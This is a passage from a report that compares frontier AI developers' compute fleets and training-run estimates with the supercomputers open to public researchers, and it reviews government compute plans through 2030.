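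Anthropic rents nearly all of its compute, so it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026), about a twentieth of its compute bill. Its commitments through 2045 total $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026), but most of that money is for compute it will use after 2026.

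Adding up each company's 2026 figures risks counting some chips twice, because SpaceX rents some of its own to other companies. SpaceX's Colossus sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of the year, but SpaceX had rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, leaving roughly 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. The Google deal takes away another 280,000. The end of 2025 is a cleaner baseline because SpaceX had not yet begun renting out its chips.

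### Research, training and inference

Only part of the 6.1 million H100e is used for work that resembles public research. Epoch AI estimates that the half of OpenAI's compute used for R&D was roughly 900,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Anthropic spends about 60% of its compute budget on R&D, which would be around 720,000 H100e if its chips were divided in the same proportion as its spending (own calculation). If the other three companies also used 50% to 60% of their compute for R&D, the five together had 3.1 to 3.7 million H100e for it (own calculation). This range is a fairer comparison with public research compute than the 6.1 million total.

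Despite rapid growth in users, most of Anthropic's compute bill was still for R&D. In the first half of 2026, the company estimated that serving customers took less than a third of the bill, Downing reports. Smaller developers spend an even larger share on R&D because they have fewer customers. In 2025, R&D made up 79% of compute spending at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai (own calculations from Epoch AI's figures).

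Most R&D compute goes to experiments, and only a small part goes to final training runs. Anthropic has begun to publish some detail about its R&D compute. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of that compute and R&D carried out by AI systems used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that the public should be able to follow.

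Six per cent of 720,000 H100e is about 43,000 H100e, roughly the compute of the whole El Capitan supercomputer (own calculation). This applies a share from July 2026 to the smaller fleet of December 2025, so it probably understates what Anthropic's safety researchers had by that summer. The 6% share is also based on a single week and on the company's own definition of safety work.

### How outsiders estimate a training run

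Analysts have two main ways of estimating the FLOP in a training run. One, which they can use if they know the hardware, is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and training time. Meta, for example, disclosed that it trained Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, on 32,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would need about 91 days to perform 10^26 operations (own calculation).

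If analysts don't know the hardware, they can start from the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word in the training text. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token, which in many recent models are only a fraction of the total. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to learn from it.

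Companies usually keep both inputs secret, so analysts have to infer them. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on the forum LessWrong, worked backwards from what Anthropic charges for its models and the profit it probably makes. He describes his reasoning in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. For the Claude Opus 4 series, he had guessed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens:

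6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's first new frontier model for 2027 would need 6 × 10^27 FLOP, twenty times his figure for Opus 4.

Estimates of this kind have become less reliable. Epoch AI notes that data on the training of closed models has been scarce since early 2025. It has also become harder to infer the size of a single training run from the number of chips a company has. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, a noticeable share of its AI division's chips, whereas a developer with the equivalent of a million H100s can run dozens of jobs the size of GPT-4's training run at once.

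Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that these stages add different amounts of capability for a given amount of compute, so a model can improve a lot without much more pretraining. Nesov suspects that developers continue pretraining existing models, so that several releases share the same early computation. An outsider who treats each release as a fresh run would count that computation more than once.

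### Kaplan's statement

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. It shows how well Anthropic's models have predicted text after pretraining. Kaplan also stated that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

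Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that some models used far less than 10^26 FLOPs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he acknowledged that the company would lose some competitive advantage by publishing this. As backslashN notes, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later stages, so those stages don't add a large uncounted total.

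Nesov's response shows how much an outside estimate can change. He now thinks the Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and were trained on about 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of his earlier figure (own calculation from his inputs). He cut his estimate for the 2027 model by the same factor, to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Both sets of inputs were plausible given Anthropic's prices, so he could not have determined from prices alone which set was right.

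The statement doesn't rule out larger runs, however. It covers most of the released models, but Nesov points out that the biggest ones, such as Claude Fable, could still have used more than 10^26. It also doesn't cover three internal models from August, September and November 2026 in Kaplan's charts, which 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes as unreleased. McCandlish said that Anthropic doesn't know its rivals' figures and believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Older estimates for Claude should therefore come down, probably by several times for the mid-sized models. Estimates for OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI have become more doubtful, but there is no clear reason to change them by a particular amount.

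The estimate of 6.1 million H100e is unaffected, because Epoch AI derived it from power, money and chip purchases, not training runs. But the picture of how Anthropic uses its share changes. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have occupied Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025 for about two and a half days, and its R&D compute could have done about 90 such runs in a year (own calculations). On the same assumptions, El Capitan would need a little over two months for one run, if it stopped its weapons simulations, and Princeton's 300 H100s would need 27 years.

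## How much compute can public researchers use today?

The largest machines that academics can apply to use together had about 95,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The five frontier developers used about 65 times as much. Smaller and undisclosed machines probably bring the public total to between 100,000 and 250,000 H100e (own calculations). AI researchers share this capacity with climate scientists, physicists and chemists, and a typical academic gets a handful of chips.

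### The largest machines

The table covers public machines outside China with at least 2,500 H100e, plus purchases that four American universities have announced. Most of the chip counts come from Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters, which Epoch no longer updates. State of AI's *COMPUTE INDEX* gives the same counts for JUPITER, Alps, ABCI 3.0 and Isambard-AI.

| Machine | AI chips | H100e | Owner | Who may use it |
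|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 44,000 | Department of Energy | Mainly Lawrence Livermore's weapons programme |
| Aurora (US) | about 60,000 Intel GPU Max | about 31,000 | Department of Energy | Researchers who win time in a competition |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 23,500 | EuroHPC and Jülich | European researchers, and companies that publish their results |
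| Alps (Switzerland) | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 | 10,800 | ETH Domain | Swiss universities |
| Hangang (South Korea), new in 2026 | about 8,500 Nvidia GH200 | about 8,500 | KISTI, a state institute | Researchers |
| Frontier (US) | 37,632 AMD MI250X | 7,300 | Department of Energy | Researchers who win time in a competition |
| ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | 6,128 Nvidia H200 | 6,100 | AIST, a state institute | Japanese industry, universities and government |
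| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5,400 | UK Research and Innovation | UK researchers and the government's AI testers |
| Tuolumne (US) | 4,608 AMD MI300A | 4,600 | Department of Energy | Lawrence Livermore scientists |
| MareNostrum 5 (Spain) | 4,480 Nvidia H100 | 4,500 | Barcelona Supercomputing Center and EuroHPC | As for JUPITER |
| Leonardo (Italy) | 13,824 Nvidia A100 | 4,400 | EuroHPC | As for JUPITER |
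| Venado (US) | 2,560 Nvidia GH200 | 2,600 | Department of Energy | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| Texas A&M, UT Austin, Harvard and Princeton | 2,044 of the H100's generation | 2,000 | The universities | Their own researchers |

The GH200 combines a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation and counts as one H100e. EuroHPC is the joint supercomputing programme of the European Union and its partner countries.

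Aurora's figure is the least certain. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen et al., 2025) describes a machine of roughly ten thousand nodes with six Intel GPUs each, but Epoch AI's list has no entry for it. Aurora reaches 69% of El Capitan's speed on the mixed-precision test, and scaling from El Capitan gives 31,000 H100e. Scaling from Frontier, which is only slightly slower than Aurora on the same test, gives just 7,400. Intel's advertised 8-bit speed gives about 50,000, which would make Aurora the largest public machine (own calculations).

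Frontier's 7,300 H100e looks low for the third-fastest machine on the TOP500 because its chips are no faster in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit. Frontier matches about 14,600 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic (own calculation).

Hangang is too new to count in the end-2025 total. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that it entered the November 2026 list at number 12 with a speed of 342.6 petaflop/s. Alps reaches 434.9 petaflop/s with 10,752 of the same chips, so Hangang probably has about 8,500 (own calculation). That is close to the planned 8,800 that Epoch AI recorded.

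Other new machines are missing from the table because their chip counts haven't been published. The US Department of Energy's Lux ranked 14th on the TOP500 list in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Two UK systems called Cambridge Zenith had joined the list in June at numbers 67 and 68. All three machines use AMD's MI355X, which is much newer than most chips in the table.

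### American universities

University clusters are small by comparison. Shu and colleagues examined more than 50 leading American research institutions and found that even strong campus machines tend to peak between 0.1 and 10 petaflop/s. About 150 H100s reach a peak of 10 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic (own calculation). Texas A&M's $45 million purchase of 760 Nvidia chips is therefore large for a campus, though a seventh the size of Isambard-AI.

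Some states have tried to pool their universities' demand for compute. New York's Empire AI, for example, gives the state's leading universities access to a shared computing centre. It is not in the table because *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) found few public details about it.

Universities are also falling behind the national laboratories. Shu and colleagues estimate that university computing grows by about 18% a year, compared with 43% for national laboratories and 78% for industry. At those rates, five years would multiply university capacity by 2.3, laboratory capacity by 6 and industrial capacity by 18 (own calculation). These rates cover scientific computing in general and are lower than those Pilz and colleagues found for AI supercomputers, but the order is the same. This suggests that public compute is increasingly concentrated in a few national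 machines rather than campus clusters.

### What is known of China

China's public compute is much harder to count. 新华网's *全球超算500强新榜单发布 中国超算蝉联榜首* (2026) reports that China has 18 machines on the November 2026 TOP500 list and the United States has 163, but Chinese owners have kept several of their largest machines off the list.

LineShine, the CPU-only machine at the top of the list, has about 45,000 processors. Based on its mixed-precision score, it would equal 5,000 to 21,000 H100e, depending on whether one scales from Frontier or El Capitan (own calculations). The 2025 total excludes it because it first appeared on the list in June 2026.

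Epoch AI's list includes Chinese GPU clusters but omits their names and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that Chinese owners had reportedly become less open after American think tanks wrote about their machines, and that Epoch AI wanted to protect its sources. Of the larger Chinese systems in operation, two are wholly public, with about 3,000 H100e each. Six more have mixed public and private ownership and total about 36,000 H100e. Three other mixed entries, totaling 43,000 H100e, are not single clusters and may overlap with the others (own sums).

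For Chinese researchers, the mixed systems may matter more than the public ones. Nagar and Eaves describe a national network, led by Huawei and the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory, that links supercomputers, data centres and AI computing centres. Chinese cities have opened more than 30 AI computing centres. The aim is to let researchers and companies buy compute as they need it, like water or electricity, but official plans don't show how much of the capacity reaches universities.

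### Totals for the three tiers

The tier 1 machines, which academics can apply to use, add up to 95,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Aurora, JUPITER and Alps make up more than two thirds of that. JUPITER and Isambard-AI, which both started in June 2025, account for almost a third, so the total was far lower a year earlier.

Tier 2 consists of El Capitan, Tuolumne and Venado, which together have about 51,000 H100e. Adding it to tier 1 reduces the gap ratio from about 65 to 42.

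For tier 3, the sovereign AI projects that companies own, the best available figure is still the rough estimate of 1.3 million H100e sold in 2025. The Chinese machines are the only operating ones of mixed ownership above 2,500 H100e in Epoch AI's list. The total here excludes tier 3 because there is no evidence of how much of its compute governments both pay for and open to researchers.

The tier 1 total needs several corrections, most of them upward. The ranges below are this report's own estimates.

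| Correction to the 95,000 H100e | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora's true AI speed | −24,000 | +19,000 |
| National machines below 2,500 H100e | +20,000 | +50,000 |
| Other university clusters | +5,000 | +30,000 |
| Chinese public machines | +6,000 | +60,000 |
| **Corrected total** | **102,000** | **254,000** |

The second row assumes 10 to 25 machines of about 2,000 H100e each, such as Finland's LUMI. The third assumes a generous 150 H100e per campus cluster and allows for universities outside the United States. For China, the low figure counts only the two public machines on Epoch AI's list. The high figure assumes that the list covers only a tenth of Chinese public compute, since Epoch AI estimates that its list covers 10% to 20% of all Chinese AI compute.

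The total would reach the low or high end only if every correction went in the same direction, so it is probably nearer the middle. A total of 150,000 H100e would make the gap ratio about 40, far below Stanford HAI's ratio of more than 1,000, which covered only universities.

### Who gets time on these machines

AI research receives only part of this capacity. Shu and colleagues list climate models, fusion, chemistry and molecular simulation among Frontier's main uses, with AI as a newer addition. Epoch AI notes that many GPU clusters do work unrelated to AI, and some lack the network links that the most demanding AI jobs need.

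The share of machine time that goes to AI is uncertain and must differ between machines, since Isambard-AI was bought for AI and Frontier was designed mainly for simulation. If the average were a third, AI researchers would have 50,000 H100e, and the five companies would have about 120 times as much. Counting only their research and development compute, the companies would still have about 60 to 75 times as much (own calculations).

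Restricted use removes most of tier 2, because outside groups can't simply apply for time on El Capitan.

Researchers compete for time on the open machines. In the United States, they apply to the Department of Energy's INCITE programme for Frontier and other large machines, or to the National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme for smaller ones. Reviewers judge the proposals, and the winners get a fixed amount of computing time. EuroHPC also takes applications, and its machines are free for academics and public bodies. Companies can apply if they promise to publish their results.

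Allocating compute through proposals suits projects whose computing needs can be planned in advance better than it suits AI research, where the result of one experiment often determines the next. A public research group that finds something unexpected may have to write another proposal before it can follow up, whereas a company's researchers can ask for more chips the same week.

Budgets also limit what the programmes can offer. Nagar and Eaves put EuroHPC's budget at about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, or about €1 billion a year for machines shared across the continent. OpenAI spent more than €1 billion on compute in an average month of 2025 (own calculation). By Nagar and Eaves' count, the pilot of a national AI research resource in the United States offered the equivalent of roughly 5,000 H100s, which they considered too little for the country's researchers.

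Shared machines also limit how long a job can run, often to a day or two and sometimes to a few hours. A longer training run must save its state, stop and rejoin the queue. If it waits 12 hours after every 24 hours of running, it takes about one and a half times as long as it would without interruption. Large jobs tend to wait longer because the scheduler has to free thousands of chips at once.

Finally, the operators divide the time among many projects. If Isambard-AI's chips were split evenly among 500 projects, each would get about 11 (own illustration). Operators sometimes favour a few large projects, but hundreds of other groups have to wait while one group uses the whole machine.

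### What academic groups have

There is less evidence on individual groups than on machines. Stanford HAI's figure of 1 to 8 GPUs covers only academics who have some access to compute. It is also a typical range, and a few groups have far more.

Shu and colleagues surveyed facilities rather than individual researchers. They included only installations with at least 100 GPUs or a speed of at least 100 teraflop/s, and left out short-term cloud credits, so the survey misses doctoral students' workstations and cloud time donated by companies. The results can show that campus machines are small, but not how many chips a group with an urgent experiment could get within a week.

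In a month at 40% utilisation, eight H100s can perform about 8 × 10^21 operations, enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens (own calculation). Researchers can learn a good deal from models of that size, and they can run or adapt much larger open-weight models on the same chips. But they can't repeat a frontier company's training experiments at near full scale.

### The largest public training runs

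Apertus is among the largest well-documented models that researchers have trained on a public machine. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in 2025. They trained its largest version, with 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens using Alps:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

OLMo, a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used less compute than Apertus. Training a version with 32 billion parameters on about 6 trillion tokens took roughly 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Apertus used about a sixteenth of 10^26 FLOP, and this version of OLMo about an eighty-seventh (own calculations). Companies have also trained models on state supercomputers. According to Nagar and Eaves, Huawei used Peng Cheng Laboratory's machines for some of its Pangu models.

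The gap between public and private compute is smaller for single training runs than for whole fleets of chips. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so many of them may have used less than sixteen times as much compute as Apertus. Private companies have a larger advantage in how many runs and experiments they can do at once.

The calculation for a run of 10^26 FLOP shows what it would take to catch up on a single run. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, one H100 performs about 1.03 × 10^21 operations in a 30-day month:

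10^26 ÷ (1.03 × 10^21) ≈ 97,000 H100-months

Isambard-AI would need about 18 months using all 5,448 of its chips. The table gives the time for other machines, assuming that each runs nothing else (own calculations).

| Machine | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| JUPITER | 4 months |
| Frontier | 7 months |
| Alps | 9 months |
| ABCI 3.0 | 16 months |
| Isambard-AI | 18 months |
| Texas A&M's 760 chips | 11 years |
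| An academic's 8 H100s | 1,000 years |

Europe already has a public machine, JUPITER, that could do such a run in four months. The main obstacle is that one project would have to displace all of JUPITER's other users for that time. On a tenth of the machine, which would be a very generous award, the run would take more than three years, and the model would be out of date before it was finished.

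The experiments behind such a run would take far longer. If the final run used a tenth of the project's total compute, roughly the share at OpenAI in 2024, the whole project would occupy JUPITER for almost three and a half years (own calculation). Building on published methods would shorten this.

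## What have governments promised to build by 2030?

Several governments plan public machines much larger than JUPITER. If they deliver everything on time, the compute open to academics would grow from about 150,000 H100e at the end of 2025 to about 750,000 at the end of 2030 (own calculation, explained below). Much of that increase depends on private investors or on a Japanese machine due at the end of the decade.

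Some plans are firmer than others. A government may have only announced a machine, or it may have funded it, signed a contract with a supplier, or installed it. The American plans below are current as of the second half of 2026. Most of the information on other countries comes from announcements made between 2024 and early 2026, and some of those plans have probably changed since.

### Turning exaflops into chips

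Governments often describe a new machine in exaflop/s, and they tend to choose the largest figure available. A machine's figure is about four times as high for 4-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit, and it doubles again if they assume that the chips can skip many zeros.

The table shows how many H100e one advertised exaflop/s represents under each convention (own calculations from the H100's 8-bit speed).

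| What the advertised figure assumes | H100e per exaflop/s |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,010 |
| 8-bit, or 16-bit with skipped zeros | 505 |
| 4-bit, or 8-bit with skipped zeros | 253 |
| 4-bit with skipped zeros | 126 |

The largest American project is a good test. In October 2025, the US government announced two machines for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago: Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives their combined speed as up to 2,200 exaflop/s, and 3DTested specifies that this is a 4-bit figure. It comes to 20 petaflop/s per chip, which is what Nvidia advertises for Blackwell in 4-bit arithmetic with skipped zeros. The conversion is then:

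1. Remove the doubling for skipped zeros: 2,200 ÷ 2 = 1,100 exaflop/s.
2. Convert from 4-bit to 8-bit: 1,100 ÷ 2 = 550 exaflop/s.
3. Divide by the H100's 8-bit speed: (550 × 10^18) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 278,000 H100e.

Counting chips also gives 278,000 H100e, based on 110,000 Blackwells at 2.53 H100e each. Dividing the advertised 2,200 exaflop/s directly by the H100's speed would give 1.1 million, which is four times too high (own calculations).

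Headline figures can be misleading, as two machines that joined the TOP500 in November 2026 show. The University of Texas advertises 80 exaflop/s for Horizon, while Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee advertises 40 for Lux, but each machine has about 4,000 chips and comes to about 10,100 H100e (own calculations). The Texas figure is higher because, unlike the Oak Ridge figure, it includes operations that the chips skip because they involve zeros.

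### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American academics time on computers owned by federal agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. NSF says the pilot has since included more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners.

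Nagar and Eaves's estimate of 5,000 H100s for NAIRR is probably a little high. They started from 3.77 exaflop/s, which implies about 0.75 petaflop/s per chip, the 16-bit speed of a slower version of the H100. At the H100's full 16-bit speed, the total would be 3,800 H100e (own calculation).

In September 2026, NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a permanent operations centre for NAIRR, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre gets $35 million in total, though some reports say $35 million a year. NSF's announcement gives no amount, but San Diego's account, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), describes a $35 million award over five years. That matches NSF's call for proposals, which GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* summarizes as one award of up to $35 million for up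 to five years.

The centre therefore has about $7 million a year and can't spend it on chips. Its job is to run a single website for applications, coordinate the owners of the machines and train users. That may well make NAIRR easier to use, but it adds no compute.

The compute itself has to come from agencies' existing machines, new ones such as Horizon, and gifts. NSF welcomed a donation of one million H100-hours from the company Voltage Park, equivalent to running 114 H100s for a year. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied the same amount of compute in about 35 minutes (own calculations).

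### Regional hubs and Horizon

NSF also plans a network of regional hubs and has about $100 million for the programme. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) describes roughly ten five-year awards of $4 million to $12 million each. The first deadline for proposals was 4 November 2026, and the next is a year later.

None of this money buys computers either. NSF will pay for support staff, training and coordination, while each group of universities must raise money for its own chips or cloud time from states, companies and donors. Applicants must show that they have or are acquiring the compute and that it will be available for all five years, but NSF sets no minimum number of chips. A state such as New York, which already has Empire AI, is in a better position to apply than a state with neither a donor nor a willing legislature,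 even though researchers in the second state may need the help more.

The hubs therefore cannot be converted into H100e. The programme could lead to some large clusters, or it could mostly pay for staff at clusters that universities would have built anyway.

NSF paid for Horizon, the clearest recent gain for American academics. The first researchers got access to its 4,000 Blackwell chips in November 2026 (Yarbrough 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*). Horizon is about five times as large as the 2024-era purchases by Texas A&M, UT Austin, Harvard and Princeton put together (own calculation). Its general-purpose processors should arrive in early 2027. AI researchers will share the machine with other fields, as they do with older public machines.

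### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy has much larger plans. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science by combining AI with the department's supercomputers, laboratories and data. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments and a first round of 278 funded projects.

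The $5 billion pays for research in fields such as energy and health as well as for computers. OpenAI planned to spend ten times as much on compute alone in 2026. Some of the $5 billion may not be new money, although Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

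**Lux**, the first new Genesis machine, is installed at Oak Ridge and runs on about 4,000 AMD chips. AMD paid part of the cost. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reserves half of the machine's time for Genesis projects and the other half for paying users and AMD's own development work. A paying customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for six months, where a node is a server with eight chips. At the $1.95 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumed for 2024, this would cost about $7 million (own calculation), so few academic groups will be customers. Only the Genesis half, about 5,000 H100e, counts here as public research compute.

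**Discovery** will follow at Oak Ridge in 2028, according to StorageReview. Tom's Hardware reports that Discovery and Lux are part of a $1 billion deal between AMD and the department. At about $24,000 per H100e, a price explained below, the deal would pay for around 40,000 H100e, which leaves about 30,000 for Discovery after subtracting Lux. This estimate is rough because chips will have improved by 2028 and Discovery must also run simulations in 64-bit arithmetic.

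**Equinox**, with 10,000 Blackwells, would provide 25,000 H100e, a little more than JUPITER. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* promised in October 2025 that construction would begin immediately, and NVIDIA (2025) expected the machine to be available in the first half of 2026. Around the middle of 2026, however, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still listed both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages".

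**Solstice**, at 253,000 H100e, matters most for the American total and is also the least certain. In July 2026, Argonne asked companies and universities how they could help build a centre with 100,000 GPUs. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the laboratory expects private investors to finance much of the centre, beginning with at least $6 billion over the first 18 months. The site, supplier and number of chips match Solstice, so this is very probably the same project under a different name.

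If the $6 billion covers all 100,000 chips, the centre would cost about $24,000 per H100e, including buildings and power equipment (own calculation). The cost per H100e would be higher if the money covers only some of the chips.

An investor who puts in $6 billion will want to earn it back, presumably by selling much of the machine's time. Argonne asked for ideas on how a group of universities and medical centres could get access, which suggests that it had not yet decided what share researchers would get. The totals here assume they get half, as on Lux. Half of Solstice would still give researchers five times as much compute as JUPITER does (own calculation).

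The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, is planning two more machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision. NNSA (2026) says they will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The totals below exclude them, so the figure for restricted government machines is a minimum.

Companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis consortium, Wilkinson reported in October (*Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026). If the whole pledge were compute at $1.95 per H100e-hour, it would pay for 47,000 H100e for three years (own calculation). The real amount must be smaller because the pledge includes software, and companies often value gifts at list price. Microsoft's separate offer includes $40 million of cloud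 and AI credits over three years, according to Burt, which would pay for fewer than 800 H100e at the same price (own calculation).

### The United Kingdom

In its July 2025 Compute Roadmap, the British government promised to expand the AI Research Resource, the group of public machines that includes Isambard-AI, from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030, with more than £1 billion of funding.

Isambard-AI's advertised speed shows how AI exaflops are counted. It is about 21 exaflop/s, or 3.9 petaflop/s per chip, which is roughly the H100's 8-bit speed when operations on zeros are skipped. Counted this way, the target of 420 exaflop/s is about 106,000 H100e. If the government switched to 4-bit figures for its future machines, it could announce meeting the target with half as much compute (own calculations).

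The next machine was due at Cambridge in spring 2026. It is probably the two Cambridge Zenith systems that joined the TOP500 in June, which would make it roughly on time. Most of the increase to 420 is still to come. The roadmap also includes up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which is mainly for simulation and is not in the totals here.

### The European Union

The EU has two programmes with similar names but very different sizes.

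AI factories are public supercomputers with support staff. Nagar and Eaves describe a plan for 15 of them by 2026, with nine new supercomputers that would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. The EU later chose 19 sites. Tripling would add about 22,000 H100e if the starting capacity excludes JUPITER, or about 70,000 with JUPITER included (own calculations). The totals below use 45,000. Academics will share these machines with start-ups and industry.

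AI gigafactories would be much larger. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to help build as many as five of them, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If the chips were Blackwells, five gigafactories would have roughly 1.3 million H100e, more than eight times the world's public research compute at the end of 2025 (own calculation).

But companies would own most of the gigafactories. Under the Commission's proposal from July 2025, the EU would pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and member states would at least match that. If governments took a third of the machines' time, in line with their share of the cost, and gave it all to researchers, the gigafactories would provide 430,000 H100e, by far the largest addition planned by any government (own calculation). But governments could also give that time to European start-ups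 or use it for public services. Without a firm promise to researchers, the gigafactories belong in tier 3, with the other company-owned sovereign AI projects.

### Asia and Canada

**Japan** is planning the largest single machine clearly meant for researchers. RIKEN, a state research institute, is developing FugakuNEXT with Fujitsu and Nvidia, and had hired Fujitsu for the basic design by 2025. The target is at least 600 exaflop/s in 8-bit arithmetic that skips zeros, or about 152,000 H100e (own calculation). RIKEN expects the machine to start work "around 2030", so a delay of a few months could push it past the end of the forecast.

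**South Korea** has already bought about 13,000 chips, mostly Blackwells, with ₩1.46 trillion (about $1 billion) from its 2025 budget. They come to about 28,000 H100e, and local cloud companies run them for the state. The government aims for 50,000 chips by about 2028, or roughly 127,000 H100e if all are Blackwells (own calculations). Companies building Korean AI models have a large claim on these chips, so the totals assume researchers get half.

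**India** mostly subsidises chips that companies own. Its AI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years, originally aimed for 10,000 GPUs. By the end of 2025 it had signed up suppliers with about 38,000. Researchers, students and start-ups rent them at a reduced price through an online marketplace. The mix includes some older chips, so 38,000 H100e is a fair guess for the whole pool. The chips belong in tier 3 because the state pays only part of the cost and researchers are only some of the users.

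**Canada** announced a C$2 billion compute strategy in December 2024. Up to C$1 billion is for public supercomputers, C$700 million supports private data centres, and C$300 million helps smaller companies rent compute. At Argonne's price, the supercomputer money would buy about 30,000 H100e (own calculation).

**China**'s plans are the hardest to convert. The National Integrated Computing Power Network, launched in 2021, connects eight regional hubs with data centres in western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. Nagar and Eaves note that official documents name universities and companies among the main intended users. But the government's targets, such as 300 exaflop/s by 2025, cover all the country's computing power, including commercial data centres. They therefore give almost no indication of what a university in Beijing can use, and the totals here include no new Chinese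 machines.

The table puts the main plans side by side.

| Plan | H100e | Due | Status | Open to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | none | 2026 to 2031 | Funded | Not a machine |
| NSF regional hubs | unknown | From 2027 | Funded, except the chips | Yes, if built |
| Horizon | 10,000 | 2026 | Installed | Yes |
| Lux | 10,000 | 2026 | Installed | Half |
| Equinox | 25,000 | 2026 | Announced | Yes |
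| Discovery | about 30,000 | 2028 | Announced | Yes |
| Solstice | 253,000 | No firm date | Announced, seeking investors | Undecided |
| UK AI Research Resource | 106,000 | 2030 | Funded, partly installed | Yes |
| EU AI factories | about 45,000 | From 2026 | Funded | Yes, shared with industry |
| EU AI gigafactories | about 1.3 million | No firm date | Announced, partly funded | Undecided |
| FugakuNEXT | 152,000 | Around 2030 | In design | Yes |
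| South Korean state purchases | 127,000 | About 2028 | Partly bought | Part |
| India's AI Mission | 38,000 | 2025 | In use | Part |
| Canadian public supercomputers | about 30,000 | No firm date | Funded | Yes |

### How earlier plans turned out

Public supercomputers usually get built, but they are often late.

| Machine | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (US) | 2018, then 2021 after a redesign | Opened to researchers in January 2025 |
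| El Capitan (US) | 2023 | Joined the TOP500 in November 2024 |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | Summer 2024 | Complete in mid-2025 |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 2024 | Started in June 2025 |
| Lux (US) | Early 2026 | Joined the TOP500 in November 2026 |
| Equinox (US) | First half of 2026 | Still in planning around mid-2026 |
| Horizon (US) | 2026 | Chips in use by November 2026, processors due in 2027 |

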